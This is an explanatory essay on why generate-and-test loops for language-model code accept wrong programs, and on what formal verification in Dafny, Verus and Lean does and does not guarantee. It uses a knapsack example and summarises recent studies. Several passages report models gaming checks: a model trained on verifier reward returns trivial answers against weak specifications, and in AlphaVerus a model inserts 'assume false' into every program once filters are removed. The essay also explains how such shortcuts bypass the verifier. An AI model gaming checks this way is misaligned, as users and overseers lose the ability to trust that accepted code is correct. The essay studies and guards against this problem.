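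These figures assume that the candidates for a task are independent and that each wrong one has the same 2% chance of acceptance. In a repair loop, however, each candidate depends on the feedback from the one before. Template reuse departs even further from these assumptions. If the knapsack tests use only capacities 10, 30 and 60, the greedy program passes every time, whatever the average acceptance rate for wrong programs on other tasks.

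Suppose the 2% is an average over tasks, and the tests accept every wrong program on 2% of tasks and none on the rest. If no candidate is right, 50 tries then end in a false acceptance on 2% of tasks, compared with 64% if the rate were the same on every task. Any variation between tasks around a given average lowers the chance of an eventual false acceptance. But on the affected tasks, the tests accept the first wrong program, so more tries can't help.

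The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the program. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with the larger HumanEval+ set for 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are presumably subtler. A rate measured on one model's programs may therefore be far too low for its successor's.

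### Searching against weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied loops that search for programs using weak tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, used the original HumanEval tests to accept programs, and used the extended tests to judge whether those programs were correct. With enough tries, weaker models matched stronger ones on the original tests, but more of their accepted programs failed the extended ones. The researchers describe these programs as fragile solutions that exploit the limits of the unit tests. Even with unlimited tries, some of the models couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

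A loop that runs and repairs programs discards every program with an error the tests detect and keeps sampling. This removes compile errors and crashes very effectively, but nearly all the mistakes that remain are silent errors in programs that pass the tests. The loop selects for such errors even if the model does not target the tests.

Iyengar presents the figures for Vicuna and GPT-4o as a replication of this study, but the two results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, whereas Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, the figure is about 3%, because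 it writes fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized errors. A right program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight, and giving up scored zero. Even though tries carried no penalty, the best number of them was often five or fewer, and it could be zero for a weak model when errors were heavily penalized. Tasks that need many tries tend to be hard ones, where few candidates are right. In the example with 5% right candidates, if a wrong program loses four points, an accepted program is worth 0.72 − 4 × 0.28, or about −0.4 points on average, so giving up would be better.

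A second check helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. Two independent checks that each let through 2% of wrong programs would together let through 0.04%. But when Iyengar examined eight language models as judges of mathematics answers, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra verdicts did help on a set of difficult science questions.

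Loops that maximise a score depend even more on the checker, because an error that inflates the score can look like progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that guided it towards valid solutions. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that calculates a bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices must grow with their size. To rule out rounding errors, they then recalculated the final bound in exact fractions, separately from the search.

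A coding loop can take the same precaution by holding back some tests, such as comparisons with a brute-force program, until it has accepted a candidate. If the candidate fails and the loop reports the failure to the model, those tests become part of the search, and the next candidate needs new held-back tests.

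## What a formal proof guarantees and what it leaves open

Each test checks one input, while formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to cover every input a program may receive, so it can catch errors that appear only at some knapsack capacities. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and if the specification is poor, the greedy program can meet it and still be wrong.

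### A specification, line by line

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification for the 0-1 knapsack problem might look like this:

```dafny
function Sum(xs: seq<int>, take: seq<bool>): int
  requires |xs| == |take|
{
  if |xs| == 0 then 0
  else (if take[0] then xs[0] else 0) + Sum(xs[1..], take[1..])
}

method Knapsack(values: seq<int>, weights: seq<int>, capacity: int)
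    returns (total: int, take: seq<bool>)
  requires |values| == |weights| && capacity >= 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |weights| ==> values[i] >= 0 && weights[i] > 0
  ensures |take| == |weights|
  ensures Sum(weights, take) <= capacity
  ensures total == Sum(values, take)
```

The helper `Sum` adds up the numbers in the list `xs` at the positions where `take` is true, and `|xs|` is the length of the list. The method `Knapsack` returns a total and a list that marks each item as taken or left out.

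The `requires` lines are preconditions, which callers must satisfy. The first requires as many values as weights and a capacity of at least zero. The second requires the value at every position `i` to be at least zero and the weight to be positive. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the program must satisfy. There must be one mark per item, the chosen items must fit, and the total must be the sum of their values.

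Let $P(x)$ mean that input $x$ satisfies the preconditions, and $Q(x,y)$ that output $y$ satisfies the postconditions for that input. If the program computes the function $f$, a proof establishes that

$$\forall x:\;P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,f(x))$$

*From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny checks this. Dafny translates the program and specification into an intermediate language called Boogie, encodes the conditions as logical formulas and passes them to Z3. Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which works out whether any values could make a formula true. In effect, it searches for values that break the specification. If it shows that none exist, the proof is complete. If it runs out of time, Dafny reports a failure, although the program may be correct.

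### The greedy program passes one specification and fails another

The specification above is weak. Suppose the greedy program also records which items it took. At capacity 50, its selection fits and is worth the 160 it reports, so all three postconditions hold. They hold on every other permitted input too, so Dafny could verify the program. It could also verify a program that takes nothing and returns 0.

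The strong specification has one more postcondition:

```dafny
  ensures forall other: seq<bool> ::
    |other| == |weights| && Sum(weights, other) <= capacity
      ==> Sum(values, other) <= total
```

Here `other` stands for any possible selection. If `other` has one mark per item and fits within the capacity, it must not be worth more than the reported total. At capacity 50, the second and third items fit and are worth 220, more than the greedy program reports, so the program violates this postcondition. It satisfies the postcondition at capacity 30, but a single permitted input that violates it rules out a proof.

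The added lines don't mention dynamic programming or any other algorithm. Someone can write them without knowing how to solve the problem or that the answer at capacity 50 is 220.

### The invariant for dynamic programming

A verifier can't trace a loop separately for every possible number of items. The author of the program has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. In the dynamic-programming solution, the outer loop handles one item per pass, and its main invariant is:

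```dafny
  invariant forall c :: 0 <= c <= capacity ==>
    best[c] == Opt(values, weights, i, c)
```

`Opt(values, weights, i, c)` is the highest value of any selection from the first `i` items that weighs at most `c`. The proof has to define it separately. Dafny then checks the invariant in three steps:

1. It holds at the start. Before the program has processed any items, every entry in `best` is 0, which is the highest value available from no items.
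2. Each pass preserves it. The best selection from `i + 1` items either leaves out the new item or includes it, and the program keeps the better of the two.
3. It implies the postcondition at the end. After the last item, `best[capacity]` is the highest value of any selection that fits.

The inner loop needs its own invariant because the table is only partly updated during a pass. Entries above `c` already take the new item into account, while the rest still describe the first `i` items:

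```dafny
  invariant forall k :: c < k <= capacity ==>
    best[k] == Opt(values, weights, i + 1, k)
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k <= c ==>
    best[k] == Opt(values, weights, i, k)
```

These invariants hold only because the inner loop runs downwards. If it ran upwards, a single item worth 120 and weighing 30 would give 240 at capacity 60, and no proof of correctness would be possible. A complete proof needs more lines than these, including some to show that the program records the right selection.

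The greedy loop also maintains an invariant that the items taken so far fit and `total` is their combined value. This is enough to prove the weak specification. No invariant can prove the strong one, because the greedy program doesn't satisfy it.

### From "verified" to "correct"

When Dafny accepts a program, it reports that the program meets its specification. To conclude that the program is correct, one needs four more premises:

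1. The specification says what the user meant.
2. Its assumptions hold wherever the program runs.
3. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof.
4. The formal model of the program matches what the machine does.

A specification can fail to match the user's intent because it is weak, wrong or contradictory. A weak one, like the first knapsack specification, accepts some incorrect outputs. A wrong one requires outputs the user didn't intend. For example, if the specification's author wrongly assumed that items could be divided, it would require a value of 240 at capacity 50, and a program that divides items would pass.

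Preconditions can also contradict each other. Suppose one line requires as many weights as values, while another, left over from a version with a dummy first item, requires one more weight than values. No input satisfies both, so the claim about "every permitted input" is true of any program, including one that always returns 999. Dafny wouldn't let other verified code call this method, but an ordinary Python program could still call the compiled version.

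Unverified code that calls verified code can also break the specification's assumptions. The knapsack preconditions rule out negative weights. If unverified code passes in an item with weight −5, the dynamic-programming solution tries to read past the end of its table. The proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that input.

A bug in Dafny or Z3 could make the verifier accept a false proof. Users can also bypass the verifier on purpose. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dafny lets a programmer mark a claim as an axiom or switch off verification for part of a program. An accepted file can therefore contain claims that nobody has proved.

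The formal model can differ from the machine. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but if someone translates the program into C with 32-bit integers, adding two items worth 1.5 billion each will typically produce a negative number. The knapsack specification also ignores memory, so it permits a capacity of 100 billion, which would require a table too large for most computers. The translation can also fail. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, 209 of 9,731 programs that Dafny had accepted could not be compiled to Python.

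Most of the research on generated code concerns the first premise, that the specification says what the user meant.

### Clover's consistency checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early way to test this premise. The method checks whether a program, its annotations (preconditions and postconditions) and its description in ordinary language all agree. Dafny checks the code against the annotations. For each of the other five checks, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three from another, and the method compares the result with the original. Dafny tries to prove that the two sets of annotations are equivalent, the two programs must give the same output on five inputs, and GPT-4 judges whether the two descriptions mean the same thing.

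The researchers wrote 60 textbook-level programs and four faulty variants of each. The table shows the results when each check had ten attempts and passed if any attempt succeeded. All figures are out of 60.

| Check | Correct versions accepted | Wrong description: rejected | Weakened annotations: rejected | Weakened annotations and description: rejected | Wrong code and annotations: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
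| Code meets annotations | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code rebuilt from annotations | 57 | 3 | 16 | 21 | 27 |
| Annotations rebuilt from description | 53 | 54 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Description rebuilt from annotations | 60 | 34 | 13 | 4 | 27 |
| Description rebuilt from code | 60 | 54 | 0 | 43 | 40 |
| Code rebuilt from description | 56 | 37 | 4 | 18 | 55 |
| All six together | 52 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

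Together, the checks accepted 87% of the correct versions and none of the faulty ones. With one attempt per check, they accepted 75% of the correct versions. Dafny alone would have accepted all 240 faulty versions, because the researchers designed each one so that its code satisfied its annotations.

Rebuilding the code from the annotations is meant to reveal weak annotations, but it caught only 16 of 60. GPT-4 probably recognised the textbook problem and filled in the requirement that the annotations left out. Rebuilding the annotations from the description caught all 60, partly because Dafny's test of equivalence is strict.

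Sun and colleagues also applied the method to an existing set of 50 Dafny programs, 33 of which were within its scope. It rejected nine, and six of these had real faults, including one with a postcondition that was too weak.

Zero acceptances out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and these were simple programs. The researchers also introduced the faults themselves, so GPT-4 had no particular tendency to repeat them. A model that treats the ratio rule as optimal could write greedy code with annotations that describe the greedy result, then make the same mistake when it reconstructs the code and annotations from a correct description. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4 wrote the code and annotations itself, and the method accepted none of its incorrect answers, but the tasks were the same textbook problems. The researchers left out cases where the code, annotations and description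 are all wrong in the same way, which no consistency check could detect.

### Proofs of very little

More recent studies have found weak specifications in verified programs. Erfan and colleagues had seven open-weight models write Dafny programs for 11 contest problems, then ran the programs on test cases from uDebug, a site for competitive programmers. They found "several instances" of programs that passed verification with weak specifications but failed the tests, for example by returning a constant that happened to satisfy the postcondition. They give no count, so we can't tell from this study how often this happens.

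Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition at all. For these programs, Dafny had checked such things as termination and valid array indices, but not whether the answer was right. The postconditions were probably missing largely because the example in the prompt had none either. Most of the programs were correct, but the evidence for this is that 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's original tests, not that Dafny accepted them.

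The researchers' own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Poor specifications, translation errors, or errors in the tests could have caused these failures. On the second set, the researchers also checked the specifications of 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 40.7% of these specifications met the benchmark's standard, so even programs that passed both checks often had inadequate specifications.

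A weak condition can be easy to miss. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most existing work judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. Weak specifications pass this test easily. A better test would be to prove that the specification is equivalent to a trusted one, but even the strongest models rarely manage such proofs.

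### Attacking a specification

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests generated specifications by asking a model to write programs that satisfy them but return wrong answers. One such program for the weak knapsack specification would always take nothing. Its output at capacity 50, a total of 0, then becomes a test that any adequate specification must reject.

They used this method to expand Verina, a benchmark for verified programming in Lean, to more than 83 times as many tests. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, and its score for writing code fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. (The paper calls these relative declines of 24% and 11%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative decline for specifications is 35%.) The attacks targeted specifications written by older models, so GPT-5.5 failed on weaknesses found in other models' work.

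The original tests also left many cases undecided. Claude Opus 4.7's specification score was between 64.6% and 77.8% on those tests, depending on how one counts the undecided cases, and between 45.5% and 50.3% on the new ones.

The method requires a correct program and the true preconditions to tell which outputs are wrong, so it suits benchmarks better than users who don't yet have a correct program. Those users can still look by hand for an obviously wrong program that meets the specification, which is a useful check. For example, they can see that a program that always returns an empty knapsack shouldn't pass, even if they don't know the best knapsack value.

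### When a model writes its own specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the situation an ordinary user would face. A model received a request in plain language, wrote a specification, and then wrote a program that had to pass verification against it. The benchmark has 100 problems in each of four languages. Its curators listed the obligations each specification should cover, and an automated check looked for clauses that logically implied them. The table shows the results without repair.

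| Language | Verified, average of four models | Verified with full coverage | Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 | Verified with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 56% | 17% | 73% | 30% |
| Java | 82% | 47% | 90% | 65% |
| Rust | 72% | 49% | 96% | 68% |
| Python | 75% | 63% | 79% | 76% |

71% of the programs verified, but only 44% both verified and had a specification that covered the whole request. About 38% of the verified programs had a specification that left something out, according to the check. In one Python example, the function should return `x` if a flag is true and `y` otherwise, but the specification covered only the first case, so a program that always returned `x` would have passed.

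The 38% may be somewhat too high, because the check gives no credit for a clause written in a form it can't process. The curators also had to settle details that short requests left open, and a model could reasonably have chosen differently.

Repairing the code with verifier feedback raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2's C programs that verified from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. Prompting the models to first list the requirements improved coverage in every setting, though it sometimes made the programs harder to verify. For Kimi K2.7 Code in Rust, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60.

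Rewarding a system only for passing verification encourages it to write less demanding specifications. Qian and colleagues prevent one form of this by freezing the specification before the model writes any code, so the model can't delete a postcondition to make the proof easier.

### Does a misunderstanding reach the specification?

A model that misunderstands how to solve a problem can still specify it correctly. The strong knapsack specification requires only that no selection that fits be worth more than the one the program returns. A model that always uses the ratio rule could write that specification, and its greedy program would then fail verification. Specifications therefore have an advantage over tests the model writes for itself, because to write a correct test the model has to work out that the answer is 220.

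However, if the model misinterprets what the user wants, the specification will probably contain the same error. The model can also copy its algorithm into the specification. For example, the specification might require the total that comes from taking items in order of ratio, a requirement the greedy program would meet.

The best evidence on copying comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*. They gave three models the requirements for programming-contest problems along with human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 incorrect, without saying which were correct. The models wrote specifications, and a verifier called Frama-C checked the programs against them. An incorrect program should fail this check if the specification is faithful.

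| Model | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Specification followed the faulty code | Specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 | 6 |

The last two columns group the incorrect programs that passed by why they passed. For every model, the more common reason was following the faulty code.

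The first two columns show how strongly a successful proof indicates that a program is correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, a correct program was about seven times as likely to verify as an incorrect one, so a successful proof multiplies the odds of correctness by about seven. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the factor is only 1.6, compared with 50 for tests that let through 2% of incorrect programs.

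Few incorrect programs passed verification, partly because few programs of any kind did. The researchers classed the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Many of the rest failed because their specifications were wrong or had invalid syntax. Of the 72 simplest incorrect programs, which had no branches or loops, 29 passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications.

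Copying the code into the postcondition is attractive because it can make the proof easy. In one task, a diamond of cells grows step by step, and a correct program computes its size with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that was closer to the request, but the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the formula. A postcondition copied from a program with a wrong formula would have been just as easy to prove.

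Having the models reason about the requirement before they saw the code made almost no difference overall. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and a judging model raised the share of incorrect programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 got slightly worse over those rounds, perhaps because it revised good specifications to fit the faulty code.

These results have limits. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode. They classified the specifications by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgment, and they couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. The faulty programs also came from other people, so the study measures how much faulty code misleads a model, not how often a model's own misunderstanding affects both its code and its specification.

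In an unfamiliar domain, the specification language may be unfamiliar as well. Erfan and colleagues cite a count of only about 779 Dafny repositories on GitHub.

An imperfect specification can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects.

### Fields without an agreed specification

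The strong knapsack specification is possible because "best" has an exact mathematical meaning. Ranking search results and flagging suspicious payments have no universally accepted definition of the right answer. Developers can prove limited properties of these programs, such as that every payment receives exactly one label, but a program that labels every payment "safe" would also have that property.

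Scientific programs often have a precise specification for only part of the task. A proof might show that a program solves a set of equations for ocean currents to within a stated error. Whether those equations describe the ocean well enough has to be checked against measurements, and researchers may disagree about which effects to include. If a code-generating model leaves out an important effect when it writes the equations, the program can solve them to within the stated error and still give a wrong forecast.

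Even a small request can have more than one valid specification. If a knapsack request doesn't specify whether the items can be divided, a verifier could accept a program for either reading, and neither proof would establish which reading the user meant.

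## How formal verification works inside the loop

Once someone has settled on a specification, a verifier can take the place of the tests in a generate-and-test loop. The loop then returns a program only if it comes with a proof that covers every permitted input. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this task "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding, and their loop has the usual steps:

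1. A person supplies a file that contains the specification and has gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps. In Dafny, this means writing the program, its loop invariants and any lemmas (separately proved facts) that the proof needs.
3. The tool inserts the model's text into a fresh copy of the file, so the model can't change the specification. It rejects text that contains a known way around the verifier.
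4. The verifier checks the file.
5. If the check fails, the tool returns the error messages, and the model revises the code, the proof or both.
6. The loop stops when the verifier accepts the file or the budget runs out.

The filter in step 3 blocks shortcuts such as `assume false`, which lets a Dafny program pass verification no matter what it computes, because anything follows from a false assumption. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) reuses its successful programs as examples in later prompts. When the researchers removed its filters, one program with `assume(false)` got into the examples, and the model was soon adding the statement to every program.

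### The loop on the knapsack problem

Suppose the file contains the strong knapsack specification, under which no selection that fits may be worth more than the returned total, and the model starts with the ratio rule. The loop might then go like this:

| Attempt | What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The greedy program, with an invariant that the chosen items fit | Dafny can't prove that no selection is worth more |
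| 2 | The same program, with a line that assumes the ratio rule is optimal | The filter rejects the assumption |
| 3 | The same program, with a lemma that claims the ratio rule is optimal | Dafny can't prove the lemma |
| 4 | Dynamic programming, with only the outer loop's invariant | Dafny can't prove that the loop preserves the invariant |
| 5 | Dynamic programming, with all the invariants and lemmas | Dafny accepts the file |

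The lemma in the third attempt is false, so no amount of work on the proof can rescue the greedy program. The fourth program is already correct, but its proof has gaps. Some of these are steps that a person would hardly notice. The specification's `Sum` function adds up a list starting from the front, while dynamic programming adds new items at the end. Dafny needs a lemma to connect the two, such as this one:

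```dafny
lemma SumLast(xs: seq<int>, take: seq<bool>)
  requires |xs| == |take| && |xs| > 0
  ensures Sum(xs, take) ==
    Sum(xs[..|xs|-1], take[..|xs|-1])
    + (if take[|xs|-1] then xs[|xs|-1] else 0)
{
  if |xs| > 1 {
    SumLast(xs[1..], take[1..]);
    assert xs[1..][..|xs|-2] == xs[..|xs|-1][1..];
    assert take[1..][..|xs|-2] == take[..|xs|-1][1..];
  }
}
```

The lemma establishes that the sum of a list's selected items equals the sum of those before the last item, plus the last item if it is selected. The proof is by induction, with the lemma calling itself on the list without its first item. The two assertions state that removing the first item and then the last leaves the same list as removing them in the opposite order. A second lemma must show that no selection from the first `i` items is worth more than `Opt`.

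The model can also change the program to make the proof easier, which Bursuc and colleagues allow. If the table has a separate row for each item, the inner loop no longer overwrites values it still needs, and its invariants become simpler. The program then uses more memory, but the specification doesn't limit it.

### Correct programs that fail verification

A failed check doesn't show that a program is wrong, because a correct program can also fail if an invariant is missing or the solver runs out of time. Dafny gives the same kind of message for the first and fourth attempts, although only the first program returns wrong values.

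*Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (Shefer, Engel et al., 2025) provides a way to estimate how often this happens. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given correct programs with their specifications and had to write only the missing proofs. In another, it was given the specification and had to write both the code and the proof. The model had five runs at each problem, with up to five rounds of repair in each, and a problem counted as solved if any run succeeded.

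| Verifier | Programs | Solved, proof only | Solved, code and proof | Most common error, proof only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 132 | 86% | 86% | Loop doesn't preserve the invariant |
| Nagini, for Python | 106 | 66% | 63% | Timeout |
| Verus, for Rust | 55 | 45% | 36% | Type error |

All the programs in the proof-only experiment were correct, but the model couldn't prove 19 in Dafny, 36 in Nagini and 30 in Verus. Having to write the code as well made little difference in Dafny and Nagini, which suggests that the proof was the harder part. The model is old, and a current one would prove more of the programs.

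These rates affect how likely a rejected program is to be correct. Suppose 80% of candidate programs are correct and the specification rules out every wrong one. If the model can prove 86% of the correct programs, as in Dafny, a rejected program still has a 36% chance of being correct. If it can prove only 45%, as in Verus, the chance is 69%, so discarding every rejected program would throw away more correct programs than wrong ones.

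Running the postcondition as a test on small inputs, much like the earlier comparison with a brute-force program, can help show whether the algorithm or the proof needs repair. If a test finds a counterexample, the model needs to change the algorithm. If thousands of small inputs reveal no error, the problem is more likely to be in the proof.

### Why more attempts don't fix a weak specification

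If the verifier is sound, a verified loop can accept a wrong program only if the specification permits it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct knapsack program with a complete proof. Under the strong specification, a loop of 50 independent attempts accepts a correct program 92% of the time and otherwise accepts nothing. Under the weak specification, which requires only that the items fit and the total match them, the greedy program can pass too. If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing the greedy program with a complete proof, the loop almost always accepts something, but 80% of the time it's the greedy program. More attempts don't change that ratio. Trivial programs are also easier to prove, so a loop that stops at its first success tends to accept them more often.

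Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), shows how training can make this worse. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it when Dafny accepted its programs. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, though this included partial credit for programs that compiled but didn't verify. Some of the gain came from weak specifications. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0.

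Tan also counts a second pattern as exploiting the specification. In a task about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. This is a problem for a benchmark meant to test whether a model can derive the formula, but less of a problem for a user, who would get the area defined in the specification.

Weak specifications are common enough to affect published success rates. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted programs by hand and found that about 9% had overly weak specifications and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language.

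### Ways to organise the search

Work from 2024 is now mostly of historical interest, but later systems still use designs it introduced. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) generated C programs and checked them with Frama-C. If none of the initial candidates verified, the tool chose one that had passed the most unit tests, returned it to the model with its errors and requested ten new versions. The tool accepted a program only if Frama-C verified it, regardless of how many tests it passed. The study excluded problems that need loops, partly because loops need invariants, so a dynamic-programming solution to the knapsack problem would have been out of scope.

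AlphaVerus used a tree search to repair Rust programs. Each node in the tree is a complete program, and the search usually spends more of its budget on programs with higher scores. The score is

$$s(y)=\frac{n_{\text{ver}}-\alpha\,n_{\text{err}}-\beta\,n_{\text{warn}}}{n_{\text{ver}}+n_{\text{unver}}}$$

where $n_{\text{ver}}$ and $n_{\text{unver}}$ count the functions in program $y$ that verify and those that don't, $n_{\text{err}}$ and $n_{\text{warn}}$ count errors and warnings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalties. With the same budget, repairing programs along separate lines instead of in a tree solved about three fewer of 85 HumanEval functions and two fewer of 78 MBPP programs, so the advantage was small.

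The score can also be misleading when the algorithm is wrong. A greedy knapsack program might fail only one postcondition, while an unfinished dynamic-programming solution fails three invariants. The greedy program would then score higher, even though no change to its proof could make it verify.

*CodeGrad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to improve the efficiency of generated code as well as its correctness. One model writes a program, and another criticises its correctness, output format, speed and handling of edge cases. In the paper's example, the first model replaces a triple loop with a single pass in response to the criticism. With GPT-4.1-mini as a critic that could run code, a small Qwen model's score on HumanEval rose from 69.5% to 88.4% after at most two rounds of revision.

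The paper calls this formal verification, but its "proof" is an explanation in ordinary language, and it names no proof checker. In the knapsack problem, a well-known proof shows that the ratio rule is optimal when items can be divided. A model could mistakenly give that proof for the version where they can't, and a critic with the same confusion could accept it, whereas Dafny would reject the lemma that the ratio rule is optimal for indivisible items.

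Speed is still worth checking, since verified loops usually don't measure it. A program that tries every subset meets the strong knapsack specification, and its proof may be easier than the one for dynamic programming. But with 50 items it must examine about a quadrillion subsets.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another MIT thesis, compared tree search with a plain agent loop in Lean. In the plain loop, GPT-5.4 kept the whole conversation in its context and could search Lean's mathematics library and submit programs at any time. In the tree search, a parent agent proposed different approaches and sent other agents to try them. Yao used tree search partly because an agent that starts with one strategy tends to keep extending it, much as a model might keep trying to prove the greedy program correct.

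The first version of the tree search discarded each agent's working history and solved 67.8% of the tasks. New agents used much of their budget repeating library searches that earlier agents had made. A later version passed the history on and solved 88.2%, but the plain loop solved 95.0% with the same number of model calls. On the hardest group of tasks, the tree search led for much of the token range but finished at 72.6%, compared with 87.1% for the plain loop. Yao attributes this to the parent's decisions, which can interrupt long work on a single proof. A fresh start may help more when the algorithm itself is wrong, but the thesis doesn't test that separately.

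Tan changed the model instead of the search. After the weak specifications were discovered, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score the tasks and kept 1,149 of 2,334. A single-attempt run on these tasks peaked at a held-out reward of 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. A second run used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts with feedback from Dafny. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but that compares a smaller model's average reward for one attempt with a larger model's success rate over four.

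| Study | Language | Model | Budget per task | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2024) | C | GPT-3.5-turbo by default | 10 programs, then up to 10 rounds of repair | 13 of 15 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) | Rust (Verus) | Llama 3.1 70B | 256 programs, then a tree up to 32 wide and 8 deep | 32.9% of HumanEval, 65.7% of MBPP |
| Tan (2026) | Dafny | Qwen3 30B, after training | 4 attempts | 31.1% |
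| Yao (2026), tree search | Lean | GPT-5.4 | 50 model calls | 88.2% |
| Yao (2026), plain loop | Lean | GPT-5.4 | 50 model calls | 95.0% |

The tasks differ too much for the last column to rank the systems, except for Yao's two rows, which use the same 423 tasks.

### The vericoding results and what has changed since

Bursuc and colleagues report the best-known results for verified code generation, with success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. These rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single model did considerably worse in each language. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a set of hard problems about arithmetic with very large numbers.

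| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The combined figures have some meaning because the verifier identifies which program passes. A user could run all nine models and keep any program the verifier accepts, at roughly nine times the cost of running one.

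The Lean figures are already out of date. Yao reran 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. The nine earlier models had together solved about 31% of them, and GPT-5 alone had solved 22.5%. In the original loop, with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6%. With reasoning, library search and a continuous conversation, it solved 60.3% after ten model calls and 95.0% after 50. Yao made all three changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Extra attempts don't explain the rise to 60.3%, because in ten calls GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 programs per task, fewer than the five allowed in the original loop. The 95.0% is the share of tasks for which a program was verified against its specification. Models had translated more than half of these specifications from other languages, and some may not match what was originally intended.

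DafnyBench measures a narrower skill, filling in the missing proof annotations in 782 existing programs. Claude 3 Opus solved 68% in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% in 2025. But Aggarwal and colleagues found that 220 of the programs verify without any annotations. If the models passed all of those, they solved about 55% and 85% of the programs that needed annotations.

*AxDafny* (2026) also uses DafnyBench and reports that most of the benefit of verifier feedback comes in the first five rounds. On a harder set of competition problems, where the model must also write the program, scores rose by 25–33% over 15 rounds.

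### Verification languages are unfamiliar too

In a verified loop, a model often has to work in a language it has rarely seen. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Verus had fewer than ten public repositories in 2024. The errors that Shefer and colleagues recorded look like they carried over from more common languages. When writing Nagini, Claude used chained comparisons such as `a < b < c`, which Python allows but Nagini does not. In Verus, it confused the unlimited integers that proofs use with the fixed-size ones in ordinary Rust. Examples can help without any training. When Aggarwal and colleagues added verified programs from their collection to GPT-4o's prompts, its score on HumanEval rose from 27.1% to 37.7%.

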